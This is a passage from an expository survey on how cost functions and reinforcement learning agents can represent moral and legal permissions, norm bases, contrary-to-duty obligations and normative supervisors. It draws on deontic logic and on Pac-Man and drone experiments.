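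Suppose a stranger and the owner of two painkillers are both in pain, and one tablet is enough for either of them. Taking one and giving the other to the stranger is clearly permitted. Giving one to the stranger and going without is perhaps also permitted, since this harms only the owner. But taking one and leaving the spare in a drawer is wrong. If the owner has only one tablet, however, taking it and giving it away are both permitted.

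This violates the expansion condition. Relieving only the owner's pain must have a higher cost than relieving only the stranger's when there are two tablets, but the same cost when there is one. Portmore's two rankings give the intuitive answer in both situations, and Brown notes that Portmore's theory violates Dominance.

Other cases violate the contraction condition. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people. Many people think it would be wrong to stop it by pushing a bystander into its path, even if the bystander would only break a leg, but permissible to divert it onto a track where it would kill the bystander. If both options are available, pushing seems permissible, because the bystander would rather break a leg than die. *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?* (Graham, 2023) discusses how the presence of one option can make another permissible in this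 way. A cost function would have to make pushing worse than doing nothing when those are the only two options, but no worse when the trolley can also be diverted.

Some threshold rules pass the test and others fail. In one of Brown's examples, an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. An act that produces 80 units is wrong if the alternatives produce 100 and 120, but right if they produce 100 and 60. This violates Dominance, because the act that produces 100 is right in both situations. A fixed threshold satisfies Dominance, because each act is on the same side of it whatever the alternatives. But if every available act is on the wrong side, nothing is permitted.

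A defender of a single ranking could reply that these examples describe the outcomes in too little detail. Taking a tablet while a spare lies in a drawer is a different outcome from taking the only tablet, so the two can have different costs. Brown considers a version of this reply that makes an outcome's value depend on the alternatives, and objects that many different rankings would then fit the same theory. Nothing would settle how an outcome in one set of alternatives compares with an outcome in another, so there would be no single "good" that everyone ought to maximise.

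This objection bears on whether a moral theory really tells people to maximise the good, but it matters much less to a designer, who needs only one cost function that works. A Markov cost can depend on the menu, because the state determines which actions are available. The designer can use the all-or-nothing cost from earlier, with 0 for every permitted action. But this cost function only copies the list of permissions, so the designer cannot use it to work out what is permitted when a new combination of options arises.

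Even this method requires at least one permitted action in each state, so it cannot represent a dilemma in which every option is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two responses to this part of Brown's argument. James Dreier holds that moral theories with such dilemmas are implausible. Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option ranks below another. A cost function cannot represent this ranking, because numbers cannot be ordered in a circle.

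### Deriving duties from optimal actions

Expected act utilitarian deontic logic instead derives an agent's duties from its rewards. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) treats each action as the set of histories still possible once the agent has taken it. The action's quality is its expected value if the agent acts optimally from then on. The agent ought to ensure A if every optimal action guarantees A, whatever happens by chance. In a version for policies, the agent ought to ensure A if every optimal policy does.

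Ties therefore create permissions. If a drone can pass a fountain on either side and both routes are optimal, it has no duty to choose one over the other. But if a headwind makes the route on the right slightly slower, the drone ought to pass on the left, even though no rule requires it. The borrower's "duty" to walk to the library arose in the same way.

The program that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote to check such duties removes these permissions. For simplicity, it breaks ties and keeps only one optimal policy. If it happened to keep the route on the left, it would report a duty to pass the fountain on the left. They point out that the program could be modified to report a duty only when every optimal policy satisfies it.

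In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main example, a drone carries hazardous material to a hospital in high winds. It earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else. The policy with the highest expected reward almost always takes the drone over a playground, so the reward by itself implies no duty to keep away. They therefore add a requirement that the drone avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75, and adjust the policy until it complies. With their best method, the expected value of the mission falls from 142 to almost 120.

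Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also let the drone fly over the playground if it visited a checkpoint for a cargo inspection. They computed one policy that avoided the playground and another that visited the checkpoint, and kept the first because the second was worth less than 40. The state did not record the visit, so the drone could not switch to the faster route after its inspection, and the permission went unused. They say visiting the checkpoint would have been better if the policy could have changed afterwards.

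*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) separates the explicit reward for an agent's mission from an implicit reward for doing its duty. In the paper's logic, fulfilling a duty means acting optimally according to the implicit reward, which nobody has written down. Makarova and Abbas recognise that this may be circular. To decide which histories should get the highest reward, a designer needs a criterion for good behaviour, and the natural criterion is the logical formula that the reward was supposed to justify. In practice, their algorithm uses the formula directly.

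### Sets of allowed actions

Another way to represent permissions is to give the agent a set of allowed actions in each state and let it choose among them by cost. A permissive controller is a policy that provides such sets so that every choice from them satisfies the requirement. An action mask removes the forbidden actions before the agent chooses, and a shield blocks a forbidden action that the agent is about to take.

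Permissions now affect what the agent does. A robot that may go through either of two doors will use whichever is more convenient that day, and an inspector can look up which actions were allowed. But by Skalse and Abate's theorem about lists of acceptable actions, a fixed mask can't express any more sets of policies than ties can. If the state does not record what the robot did at the inner door, a mask that prevents it from having both doors open at once must keep one permanently shut. If the state does record this, the mask needs to block the outer door only while the inner one is open.

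Makarova and Abbas use lists of permitted actions that change during training. Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies a requirement such as "reach the target with a probability of at least 0.4". In each state, it keeps only the actions that leave this probability high enough, then picks the best one for the mission. The probability also depends on what the agent does in other states, so the algorithm recalculates the lists as the policy changes.

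Makarova and Abbas prove that the algorithm ends with a policy that no single permitted change can improve, though a better policy may exist. The reason is much the same as in the airlock example, where moving from one acceptable policy to another could require passing through an unacceptable one. The algorithm found the best policy in a test with four states but stopped at a worse one in a test with six, so they had it try some permitted actions at random. For the harder of two requirements, it then found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

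Shields can also hide what an agent has learned. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas trained agents on 24 randomly generated grids where they could earn points by collecting coins, but had to keep the probability of avoiding all coins above 0.75. A shield blocked any action that would violate this requirement. For some initial guesses about the rewards, agents that learned only to maximise reward never broke the rule during training, but without the shield they would have complied less than 20% of the time on average. The designer then has to keep the shield after training, or train the policy itself to comply.

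## Explicit permission

Suppose a library's rules say that borrowers may take books on holiday, and the librarian crosses out that sentence. Taking a book to the seaside is still weakly permitted, meaning that no rule forbids it. Many logicians hold that the librarian has removed a strong permission, meaning one that a rule explicitly grants. Cost functions that represent permission with ties or thresholds cannot capture this difference, because crossing out the sentence changes no borrower's costs.

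### Acts that nobody has considered

Georg Henrik von Wright, one of the founders of deontic logic, rejected his earlier view that permission is just the absence of a prohibition in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963). He argued that nobody can list every possible act, because new kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change. For example, people could not get drunk before someone discovered how to make alcohol. So there are always acts that an authority has never thought about. These acts are not forbidden, but the authority has not decided to permit them either. Von Wright calls an act strongly permitted if it is not forbidden and some norm of the authority covers it. The authority need not have mentioned the act, since a permission can follow from its other norms.

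Von Wright calls a set of norms open if it leaves some acts uncovered, and closed if it doesn't. An authority can close an open set with a rule that permits everything not already forbidden. The opposite rule, which forbids everything not already permitted, can lead to a contradiction. If no norm permits either doing something or leaving it undone, the rule forbids both.

A cost function has no such gaps, because it gives a number to every act in the designer's model. Perhaps the library opened before borrowers had phones that could photograph a page. If the designer's default cost is 0, photographing a page has the same cost as an act that the librarian considered and allowed, so an observer cannot use the costs to distinguish them. This is a failure in the verdict sense, and it affects costs on whole outcomes as well as Markov costs.

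Monti (2013) explains in *Sin permiso* that the legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin defined the two kinds of permission in terms of a set of norms and its logical consequences. An act is strongly permitted if the consequences include a norm that permits it, and weakly permitted if they include no norm that prohibits it. On these definitions, unlike von Wright's, an act can be strongly permitted without being weakly permitted, because a badly drafted set of norms may both permit and prohibit it.

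### The case against permissive norms

The legal philosopher Alf Ross denied that permissive norms exist. He pointed out that a set of norms containing only obligations can guide people, whereas a set containing only permissions cannot. If nothing is forbidden, it makes no difference to learn that you may go hunting. Alchourrón and Bulygin accepted this point. According to Monti, Ross thought that statements of permission do one of three other jobs:

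1. **Marking an exception.** A ban on hunting and a permission to hunt on public holidays amount to a single norm, which bans hunting on all other days.
2. **Repealing a ban.** A later law that permits hunting removes the earlier prohibition and puts nothing in its place.
3. **Limiting a power.** A constitutional freedom restricts the laws that a legislature is able to make.

Alchourrón and Bulygin replied that explicit permissions matter when one authority ranks above another. A branch librarian can ban holiday loans if the city's library service has merely never forbidden them, but not if the service explicitly allows them. Ross would count this as the third job, a limit on the librarian's power rather than a norm for borrowers. Monti sides with Ross and concludes that logicians should give up the idea of permissive norms unless someone offers better reasons for it.

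Von Wright was attracted to the idea that a permission is a ban on interfering with someone, though he did not settle on it. He distinguished three strengths of permission. With a toleration, the authority only declares that it will not interfere. A right adds a ban on anyone else's preventing the act, and a claim adds a command to make the act possible. If a constitution grants Mr X a right to work but no employer has a job for him, he has no work even though no employer has hindered him. Mr X's own cost for working would be 0 under all three strengths, which would differ only in the costs of the people who might hinder or help him.

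*Overcoming von Wright's anxiety* (2024) revisits the question of whether permission reduces to obligation, and *Varieties of permission and judicial discretion* examines a proposal by Ruiz Manero to replace "strong" and "weak" with "protected" and "unprotected". A designer can leave the question open, but Ross's three jobs are still useful because they affect a cost function differently. The first two lower the cost of some act, while the third may leave every current cost unchanged.

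### Negative, static and dynamic permission

In 2003 the logicians David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre divided permissions into three kinds. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2023) extends their account to a larger family of logics. The account starts with a list of conditional obligations and a list of conditional permissions.

- **Negative permission** is weak permission. An act is negatively permitted in some circumstances if the obligations do not forbid it there.
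- **Static positive permission** comes from the list of permissions. To test an act, we take at most one permission from the list, treat it as an obligation, and add it to the real obligations. If the act is now obligatory, it is statically permitted.
- **Dynamic positive permission** concerns bans that do not exist yet. To test an act, we add a ban on it to the obligations. If the enlarged list forbids something that is statically permitted, the act is dynamically permitted.

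The static test uses one permission at a time because, as in the airlock example, permission to do each of two things doesn't imply permission to do both. If a robot may open the inner door and may open the outer door, adding both permissions as obligations would require it to open both, and we would wrongly conclude that it may.

A borrower or an inspector can use static permission to check what the current rules allow, while a librarian can use dynamic permission to check which rules can still be added. The two differ when permissions have conditions. If members may use the library's reading room and no other rule mentions it, a non-member has no static permission to go in. But a ban on anyone using the room would conflict with the members' permission, so "People may use the reading room" is dynamically permitted with no condition attached.

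Logicians call this step input weakening, and some object to it. *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* changes the definitions to avoid it. When a permission contradicts an obligation, Makinson and van der Torre's account treats the whole code as inconsistent, whereas the later theory gives the permission priority and cuts back the obligations accordingly.

### A bonus that cancels a penalty

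In their work on the merchant, Neufeld and colleagues use permissions only to mark exceptions to a general rule. They note that Mīmāṃsā, a Sanskrit school of philosophy, recognises no other kind of permission. In their encoding, the agent incurs a penalty whenever it does what the rule forbids, and receives a bonus of the same size if the permission covers the circumstances. Both arrive at the same step, so they cancel regardless of discounting.

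One norm base forbids the merchant to take wood, with a penalty of 100. A permission with a bonus of 100 applies when the merchant is carrying no wood. Taking the first piece therefore has a net penalty of 0, and taking the second has a net penalty of 100. The trained merchant took wood only once.

The encoding works as long as nothing else changes. We can test it by changing one norm or number at a time and leaving the bonus at 100:

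| Change | Net penalty for the first piece | Net penalty for a second piece |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Drop the ban | −100 | 0 |
| Raise the penalty to 150 | 50 | 150 |
| Add a second ban, with a penalty of 80 | 80 | 180 |

Dropping the ban should make the permission redundant. Instead, the merchant now earns 100 for taking wood, even if the wood is worthless. If the merchant could throw a piece away for less than 100, it would gain by throwing it away and taking another.

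With a penalty of 150, the merchant still loses 50 for a permitted action, so it would leave the first piece alone if the wood were worth less than 50.

The second ban might forbid taking wood after sunset. If the permission was only an exception to the first ban, a penalty of 80 after sunset is correct. If the merchant was meant to be free to take one piece at any hour, the bonus has to be 100 before sunset and 180 after. The designer then needs a separate bonus for each ban that the permission lifts, and has to update it whenever the penalty for that ban changes.

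Olszewski and colleagues define something as obligatory if it follows from the list of obligations and no strong permission contradicts it. A contradicting permission therefore removes the duty itself, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. A designer can get the same effect for one ban by penalising the merchant only when it takes wood while already carrying some. The first piece then has no penalty, however large the penalty for taking more, and removing the ban leaves no bonus behind.

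Ross reduced a ban and its exception to a single norm. That norm produces the same costs as the original ban and bonus, so an observer cannot tell from the costs whether anyone issued a permission. Defeasible deontic logic can keep the permission as a separate entry by using defeaters, which are rules that only block other rules.

A bonus also does not cancel any duty that the act triggers. In the Pac-Man study, one norm requires the agent to stop after eating a ghost of either colour. The researchers never combined this norm with the permission to eat blue ghosts. If they had, the agent would still have had to stop after eating a blue ghost, because eating any ghost triggers the duty, whether or not it breaks the ban. To avoid this, they would have had to rewrite the duty to cover only orange ghosts.

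In *Permission in a Kelsenian Perspective*, Ciabattoni, Parent and Sartor link each prohibition to its own mark of disapproval and each permission to its own mark of approval, so permissions do not offset prohibitions. Disapproval commits the authority to punish, and approval commits it to refrain from punishing, which is different from giving a reward. In one of their examples, a park bans dogs but also permits dogs on a leash. Someone who walks a leashed dog there receives both marks, so the contradiction in the rules is visible. If the marks were replaced by a penalty of 100 and a bonus of 100, they would add up to 0, the same total as for walking without a dog.

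### A permission that changes no cost

The library service's permission for holiday loans is a case where the costs do not differ at all, at least at first. No branch bans such loans, so a borrower who takes a book to the seaside incurs no penalty, with or without the permission. Then a branch librarian puts up a notice that forbids it, with a penalty of 10:

| Rule made by the library service | Borrower's penalty before the notice | Borrower's penalty after the notice |
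|---|---|---|
| Holiday loans explicitly allowed | 0 | 0 |
| No rule about holiday loans | 0 | 10 |

Before the notice goes up, the two rows are the same, so nobody could recover the permission from the borrower's current penalties. That gap does no harm in the optimum or ranking sense until the librarian acts. After that, an agent with the wrong row either ignores a valid ban or obeys one that has no force.

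A single Markov cost can represent both rows if the state records which authority made which rule. A cost on whole outcomes can do the same if each outcome includes the history of the rules. But the designer must first determine whether the notice is valid, which requires the norm base and the order of authority.

Following von Wright's suggestion, the designer could instead penalize the librarian for putting up the notice, which treats the notice as a violation. On Ross's view, the notice has no effect, so the librarian has not violated anything and a penalty would be a mistake. Borrowers would also still need to know whether to obey the notice.

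### Blue ghosts and orange ghosts

Neufeld and colleagues measured how often trained agents used a permission in Pac-Man. Their Vegetarian norm base bans eating ghosts but permits eating blue ones, so only eating orange ghosts is forbidden. Another norm base adds a duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.

| Average per game | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ghosts eaten, no norms | 1.85 | 1.82 |
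| Blue ghosts eaten, Vegetarian | 1.90 | 0.73 |
| Orange ghosts eaten, Vegetarian | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Game score, Vegetarian | 1,214 | 963 |
| Blue ghosts eaten, with the added duty | 1.86 | 1.79 |
| Orange ghosts eaten, with the added duty | 0.21 | 0.40 |

DQN agents with permission to eat blue ghosts ate slightly more of them than agents without norms did, while the PPO agents ate about 60% fewer. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO probably had more trouble telling the ghosts apart because of the features they chose to describe the game. Their results for DQN agents that learned from images fit this explanation. Both colours turn pale when the ghosts are edible, and these agents ate 1.58 blue ghosts and 0.10 orange ones per game.

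With the added duty, however, the PPO agents ate more than four times as many blue ghosts as orange ones, so they could distinguish them to some extent. Difficulty telling the ghosts apart therefore cannot fully explain the results. The agents used the permission, but committed more violations in doing so.

The size of the penalty affects which mistake such an agent makes. Suppose an agent is right nine times out of ten when it judges a ghost to be blue. Eating the ghost earns 200 points and carries a one-in-ten chance of the penalty p, so it is worthwhile only if 0.1p is less than 200. If the penalty is above 2,000, the agent avoids blue ghosts too. The researchers tried penalties well above 2,000 and chose them separately for each norm base, which may explain part of the difference between the two PPO results. A penalty can be too high when a permitted act looks like a forbidden one, whereas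 the merchant's penalty for taking wood had no upper limit.

### Whether an unused permission is a failure

An agent that never uses a permission has not violated anything. If borrowers may take books on holiday, one who spends every holiday at home is as good a borrower as one who takes a book to the seaside. Counting how often an agent uses a permission is therefore a poor test by itself. A designer could raise the count by offering a larger bonus, but that would turn the permission into an inducement.

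A better test is whether the agent would have done the permitted act if no norm had applied. The PPO agents without norms ate 1.82 blue ghosts per game, each worth 200 points. The drop to 0.73 under the ban suggests that it also discouraged an act it did not cover. The training failed in this respect, although the agent violated no norm. In von Wright's terms, the agents had a toleration but not a claim, because nobody had made sure they could recognise a blue ghost.

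The measure that Neufeld and colleagues used to choose penalties has no term for unused permissions, so leaving a permission unused affects it only by lowering the game score. Compared with DQN, the PPO agents lose about 0.14 on this measure because their game score is lower. They gain about the same amount by eating fewer orange ghosts, if we give the ban on eating them a weight of 10 and assume at most two violations per game. The two therefore rank almost equally, although the PPO agents used the permission less than half as often.

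### What else a permission opens

In "A Problem about Permission" (1979), David Lewis asked which outcomes become permissible when someone grants a permission. In his example, a slave has orders to carry rocks every day of the week, and the master then permits a day off on Friday. This makes some outcomes without work on Friday permissible, but not all, since the slave still may not take Saturday off.

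With a cost function, the natural answer is that the permission allows the lowest-cost outcomes among those with Friday off. We can test this by adding a contrary-to-duty obligation to carry a double load on the day after a missed day. Missing a day has a cost of 10, and failing to carry the double load has a cost of 5.

| Outcome | Cost before the permission |
|---|---|
| Works every day | 0 |
| Friday off, double load on Saturday | 10 |
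| Friday off, normal load on Saturday | 15 |
| Friday and Saturday off | At least 25 |

The answer correctly keeps Saturday's work compulsory. But it newly permits only the outcome in which the slave works a double load on Saturday, so he has to make up for a day off that the master allowed. A bonus of 10 for taking Friday off gives the same result, because it lowers the last three costs equally.

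The best reply to Lewis is to change the norms first and then work out which outcomes they allow. If the permission suspends Friday's duty, a free Friday no longer counts as a missed day, so the duty to carry a double load never arises and a normal load on Saturday is enough. The theory that cuts back obligations to make room for permissions takes this approach.

An explicit permission does not always determine how the norms should change. If the norm base contains only "carry rocks every day" and the slave is permitted to take Friday off, deleting that norm would free him for the whole week, so the designer has to exempt Friday and keep the rest. Sometimes two norms forbid an act only in combination. A worker who must tell the foreman before taking an afternoon off, and must not disturb the foreman, cannot take an afternoon off without breaking a rule. If the owner then permits a free afternoon,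 suspending either rule would make it possible, and the permission does not specify which. With a cost function, the worker would break the rule with the smaller penalty, whether or not the owner meant to suspend that one.

The same problem arises when an instruction seems to permit the steps needed to carry it out. For example, an assistant told to clear a desk may wonder whether that permits throwing away the papers on it.

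### Tea or coffee

A guest who hears "you may have tea or coffee" will conclude that tea is allowed and that coffee is allowed. Logicians call this free choice permission. Standard deontic logic does not support the conclusion, because "tea or coffee" is permitted whenever the guest has tea in at least one ideal world, even if coffee is forbidden.

Adding the inference as a new rule has absurd results. If tea is permitted, standard deontic logic implies that "tea or arson" is permitted. The new rule then implies that arson is permitted.

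One reply is that the host grants a strong permission. Under a definition that Ciabattoni and colleagues trace to Anderson, an act is permitted when doing it guarantees that no sanction follows. Permission then depends on the highest-cost way of doing something, rather than the lowest-cost way as in standard deontic logic. If every way of having tea or coffee is free of sanctions, so is every way of having tea, and the guest's conclusion follows. The argument about arson fails because some ways of doing "tea or arson" bring a sanction.

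But the definition is too strict. Having tea and stealing the spoons is a way of having tea, so tea is not permitted if theft is punishable. Ciabattoni and colleagues avoid this by linking an approval only to the least specific description that qualifies for it, so approval of tea does not extend to tea with theft. However, the same restriction blocks the guest's conclusion, because "tea" is also more specific than "tea or coffee".

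A more convincing reply keeps the logic unchanged and explains the conclusion by how people talk. A host who was willing to serve only tea would not have mentioned coffee. The host can also cancel the suggestion by adding "but I forget which". That would contradict the original sentence if it meant that both drinks were allowed. And "you may not have tea or coffee" rules out both drinks, as the ordinary meaning of "or" predicts.

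The designer of a cost function has to specify what the host meant. If hot drinks normally carry a penalty of 100, separate bonuses of 100 for tea and coffee would let the guest have both. The host probably meant one cup, which the designer can express with a single bonus for the first drink. The state must then record whether the guest has already had one, just as the merchant's state records whether it is carrying wood.

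## How multi-agent systems represent norms

To write the guest's bonuses, a designer has to know what the host allowed and for how many cups. Researchers who study normative multi-agent systems keep this kind of information in a separate norm base, which the agents or a supervising program can consult. A multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots that act independently in a shared environment, such as delivery robots from several firms that cross the same courtyard.

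*Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) defines a normative multi-agent system as one that represents norms explicitly, lets agents decide whether to follow them, and specifies how far agents may change them. An agent with a cost function can decide whether to follow a norm, because it can accept the penalty for breaking it, but nothing it does changes the cost function.

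Pigozzi and van der Torre list fifteen open problems in the field. Beyond contrary-to-duty obligations, conflicts and permissions, several concern the norm base as a whole: when a set of norms is coherent, how to revise it, how to merge the norms of two organisations, and what an agent ought to do if it cannot assume that others will comply. An earlier list, *Ten Philosophical Problems in Deontic Logic* (Hansen, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2007), begins with how to represent norms formally.

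Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre, in *Normative Systems in Computer Science*, advise designers to distinguish norms from obligations. "Borrowers must return a book within three weeks" is a norm. "Maria must return this atlas by 22 March" is an obligation, which follows from the norm and the fact that she borrowed the atlas on 1 March. When Maria returns it, the obligation ends but the norm remains. A charge for still having the atlas on 23 March represents only Maria's obligation, and many different norms could have led to that obligation.

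### A norm record, field by field

A norm base can store each norm as a record with several fields. *Rules and Norms* (Gordon, Rotolo and Governatori) starts from von Wright's view that a complete prescription specifies who must, may or must not do what, and in what circumstances. It adds properties that matter in law, including the authority that made the rule, where the rule applies, when it is in force and when its effects hold.

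We can test whether a field survives in a cost function by changing that field and leaving the rest of the record alone. If the costs have to change too, the field survives. For the library's deadline, the results are:

| Field | Entry | What one cost function keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Obligation | Nothing, since an optional extension at the same price has the same costs |
| Addressee | Whoever borrows the book | The addressee, because the charge goes into that person's cost function |
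| Owed to | The library | Nothing |
| Trigger | Taking the book out | The trigger, if the state records the loan |
| Content | Returning the book | The content |
| Deadline | Three weeks after the loan | The deadline, if the state records when the loan began |
| Sanction | A fine of 10 | The amount, but not the fact that it is a fine |
| Issuing authority | The city's library service | Nothing, until another authority makes a conflicting rule |

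The cost function preserves only the fields of the record that affect the borrower's behaviour under the current rules. The others are lost in the verdict sense, whether the cost is Markov or defined on whole outcomes. A designer could store the entire record in the state and let the cost depend on it, but the state would then contain the norm base.

Legal applications must also link each record to the text of the law. Gordon and colleagues ask for a one-to-one correspondence between formal rules and the passages that express them. A general rule and an exception in another section should therefore remain two records, but a cost function merges them. According to a paper published by the European Commission (2024), linking each formal rule to its source text preserves the rule's legal validity and helps judges and other legal professionals trust the reasoning.

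Existing formats meet these requirements to different degrees. SBVR, a standard for business rules, has operators for obligation and permission, but Gordon and colleagues object that it treats "if A, then it ought to be that B" as equivalent to "it ought to be that if A, then B". These two forms gave different results for Chisholm's sentences. SBVR also left contrary-to-duty obligations to future versions. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2020) extends RuleML, a general rule language, with features specific to legal norms.

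### Turning right on red

A constitutive norm specifies what counts as what. Neufeld gives an example from traffic law, which we can write as four norms:

- Drivers must not proceed at a red light.
- Drivers may turn right at a red light if it is safe.
- Turning right counts as proceeding.
- Moving within 1 metre of another object counts as unsafe.

The third norm may look redundant, but removing it changes one of the verdicts:

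| Action at a red light | With all four norms | Without the third norm |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight on | Violation | Violation |
| Turns right, 3 metres from anything | Permitted | Not forbidden |
| Turns right, half a metre from a cyclist | Violation | Not forbidden |

If turning right does not count as proceeding, the ban does not cover it, and a dangerous turn breaks no rule. The permission is then also unnecessary, because it makes an exception to a ban that never applied.

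A designer can express the results of all four norms, in both the optimum and the ranking sense, by giving the three actions costs of 1, 0 and 1. But no entry in the cost function corresponds to "turning right counts as proceeding", because nobody can obey or violate that norm, so there is nothing to penalise. The norm instead affects the cost of every right turn at every red light.

A norm base is easier to update than a cost function when a definition changes. If the legislature raises the safe distance from 1 metre to 2, someone with a norm base edits one number. With only a cost function, they have to find and change the cost of every state in which a car turns right between 1 and 2 metres from something, then do the same for any other rule that depends on safety, such as a rule about overtaking.

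Neufeld built a Pac-Man norm base whose only duty is to be benevolent. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Under further norms, moving into the same cell as a scared ghost counts as eating it. Pac-Man should therefore behave as it would under a direct ban on eating the blue ghost, and one cost function fits both norm bases. For a maze that also had an orange ghost, Neufeld extended the duty by adding one norm, under which eating the orange ghost counts as eating a person.

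Some logicians treat obligations as constitutive norms. According to a survey by Broersen and colleagues (2013), Davide Grossi argued that "A is obligatory" can mean that failing to do A counts as a violation, much as in Anderson's reduction. For Pac-Man, moving north might count as eating a ghost, which counts as eating a person, which counts as a violation. A cost function assigns a number to moving north but omits these intermediate steps.

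### The power to change a norm

Some norms give people the power to change other norms. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a worker's power to terminate a work contract. This is more than a permission, because using the power changes what other people must do. Once the worker resigns, the employer no longer has to pay wages for later months.

A cost for resigning can represent how much the worker wants to leave, but not the resignation's effect on the employer. A designer can include "contract in force" in the state and let the employer's costs depend on it. The transition function then represents the worker's power to resign, because it determines whose resignation letter ends the contract. If a visitor hands in a letter on the worker's behalf, the contract continues, and the designer should not penalise the visitor unless another norm forbids such letters.

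Waiving and repealing norms raise the question of what happens to past violations. Gordon and colleagues distinguish two kinds of repeal. After an abrogation, the old rule still applies to events that happened before it. An annulment removes the rule as if nobody had ever made it.

Suppose a branch librarian bans holiday loans with a charge of 10, a borrower breaks the ban, and the city's library service removes the ban ten steps later. From then on, taking a book on holiday carries no charge, whether the service abrogated the ban or annulled it. But the borrower's earlier violation stands only if the service abrogated the ban.

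To cancel the earlier charge, a designer has to refund 10/γ¹⁰ at the time of the annulment, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, the refund is about 28.7. The borrower's total is then the same as if the charge had never existed. The system can reach the right verdict without a refund if it keeps a record of the ban with the dates of its introduction and annulment. Gordon and colleagues point out that designers cannot simply delete invalid rules if they need to reason about the past.

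Broersen and colleagues note that someone who adds a norm that conflicts with existing ones can also restore coherence by modifying those norms instead of removing any. A numerical penalty offers less guidance about how to do this. Changing the penalty changes how strongly the agent avoids the act, whereas modifying a norm might change who must avoid it, or when.

### Duties to a particular party

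Many duties are owed to someone in particular. Suppose Bob buys Ann a cake, and a courier robot must deliver it by noon. The robot's cost is 0 if it arrives on time and 10 if it is late. These costs would be the same whether the robot owed the duty to Bob, who paid for the delivery, or to Ann, who is waiting for the cake.

The difference matters once Ann calls to say the evening would suit her better. If the robot owes it to Ann to be on time, she can waive the deadline, and the cost of arriving in the evening should fall to 0. If it owes this to Bob, the cost should stay at 10 until Bob agrees. The robot also needs to know who is entitled to an apology or a refund if it is late without permission.

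A designer can handle this case by adding "deadline waived by the right person" to the state. A single Markov cost then makes the robot behave correctly. But whoever sets that entry has to know who the right person is, and the original costs of 0 and 10 do not contain that information. For a robot with hundreds of customers, looking up the right person in a record is simpler than anticipating every possible phone call.

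### Input/output logic

A norm base also needs a method for deriving obligations. One difficulty, known as Jørgensen's dilemma, is that ordinary logic draws conclusions from statements that are true or false, and norms seem to be neither. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre's input/output logic, published in 2000, avoids the problem by treating norms as rules that take facts as input and produce obligations as output.

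In its simplest version, each norm is a pair consisting of a condition and a duty. We work out what follows from the facts, collect the duties whose conditions are met, and then work out what follows from those duties. Chisholm's norms become:

- (always, go)
- (go, tell)
- (not go, do not tell)

Suppose the input is that the man does not go. The conditions of the first and third norms are met, so the output contains a duty to go and a duty not to tell. The duty to go conflicts with the input, which shows that the man has violated it.

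To find out what he should do now, we look for the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the input. There is only one, and it leaves out the duty to go. Its output is that he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. The method therefore provides the detachment that the best-worlds account lacked, and comparing the two outputs shows which duty he broke.

Pigozzi and van der Torre describe the input in such problems as "unalterably true", so someone still has to choose whether the input in the example includes a decision to stay at home.

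### Blocking violations and punishing them

Once a system can identify violations, its designer can either make them impossible (regimentation) or allow them and attach consequences (enforcement). For example, the parking ban on Mill Street could be regimented with a bollard that physically prevents parking, or enforced by a warden who penalizes drivers who park there.

Regimentation works regardless of what the agent wants, so the designer doesn't have to set a penalty large enough to outweigh the agent's other costs. But it also blocks justified violations that the designer didn't plan for, as when a bollard stops an ambulance. And if nobody can break the primary norm, any contrary-to-duty obligation attached to it never applies. Enforcement leaves room for justified violations, but an agent may also break the norm whenever the benefit to itself outweighs the penalty.

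In *Norm compliance for reinforcement learning agents*, Neufeld (2023) developed a version of each approach around one program, the normative supervisor. The supervisor can mask a trained agent's actions, or it can penalize the agent during training, as in the theorem-prover method described earlier. After running experiments, Neufeld concluded that both methods are effective but flawed, and that they work best together.

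### The normative supervisor, step by step

The supervisor sits between an agent and its environment. When it filters actions, it repeats the following steps every time the agent is about to act:

1. **Translate the state.** The supervisor receives labels that describe the current state, such as the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and whether a ghost is scared. It turns these into a list of facts.
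2. **Translate the norms.** It turns obligations and prohibitions into rules of defeasible deontic logic, and permissions into defeaters. It also adds the constitutive norms that matter in the current state.
3. **Run the prover.** A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which actions are obligatory and which are forbidden.
4. **Filter the actions.** The supervisor removes the forbidden ones. The agent then picks whichever remaining action its training rates highest.
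5. **Fall back on the lesser evil.** If no action is left, the supervisor scores all the available actions by how much of the norm base they violate, and offers the agent only those with the best score.

Pac-Man needs the fallback when it is in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side. It could eat a ghost by moving either way, or by standing still, because the ghosts move too. To score an action, the supervisor adds it to the theory as if it were obligatory, then counts how many norms apply and how many are defeated.

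The fallback can also handle contrary-to-duty obligations. In one test, the supervisor's designers added a norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so standing still. In a position where every action could violate the ban on eating ghosts, the supervisor then recommended only standing still.

The supervisor needs no transition function, because it judges one action at a time from the labels of the current state. This makes the supervisor easy to add to an existing agent, but it cannot plan ahead. Neufeld gives the example of a car whose route crosses private land it must not enter. A supervised car drives up to the boundary and has to turn back, while a car that learned about the ban during training could take a different road from the start.

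### One ghost on a small grid

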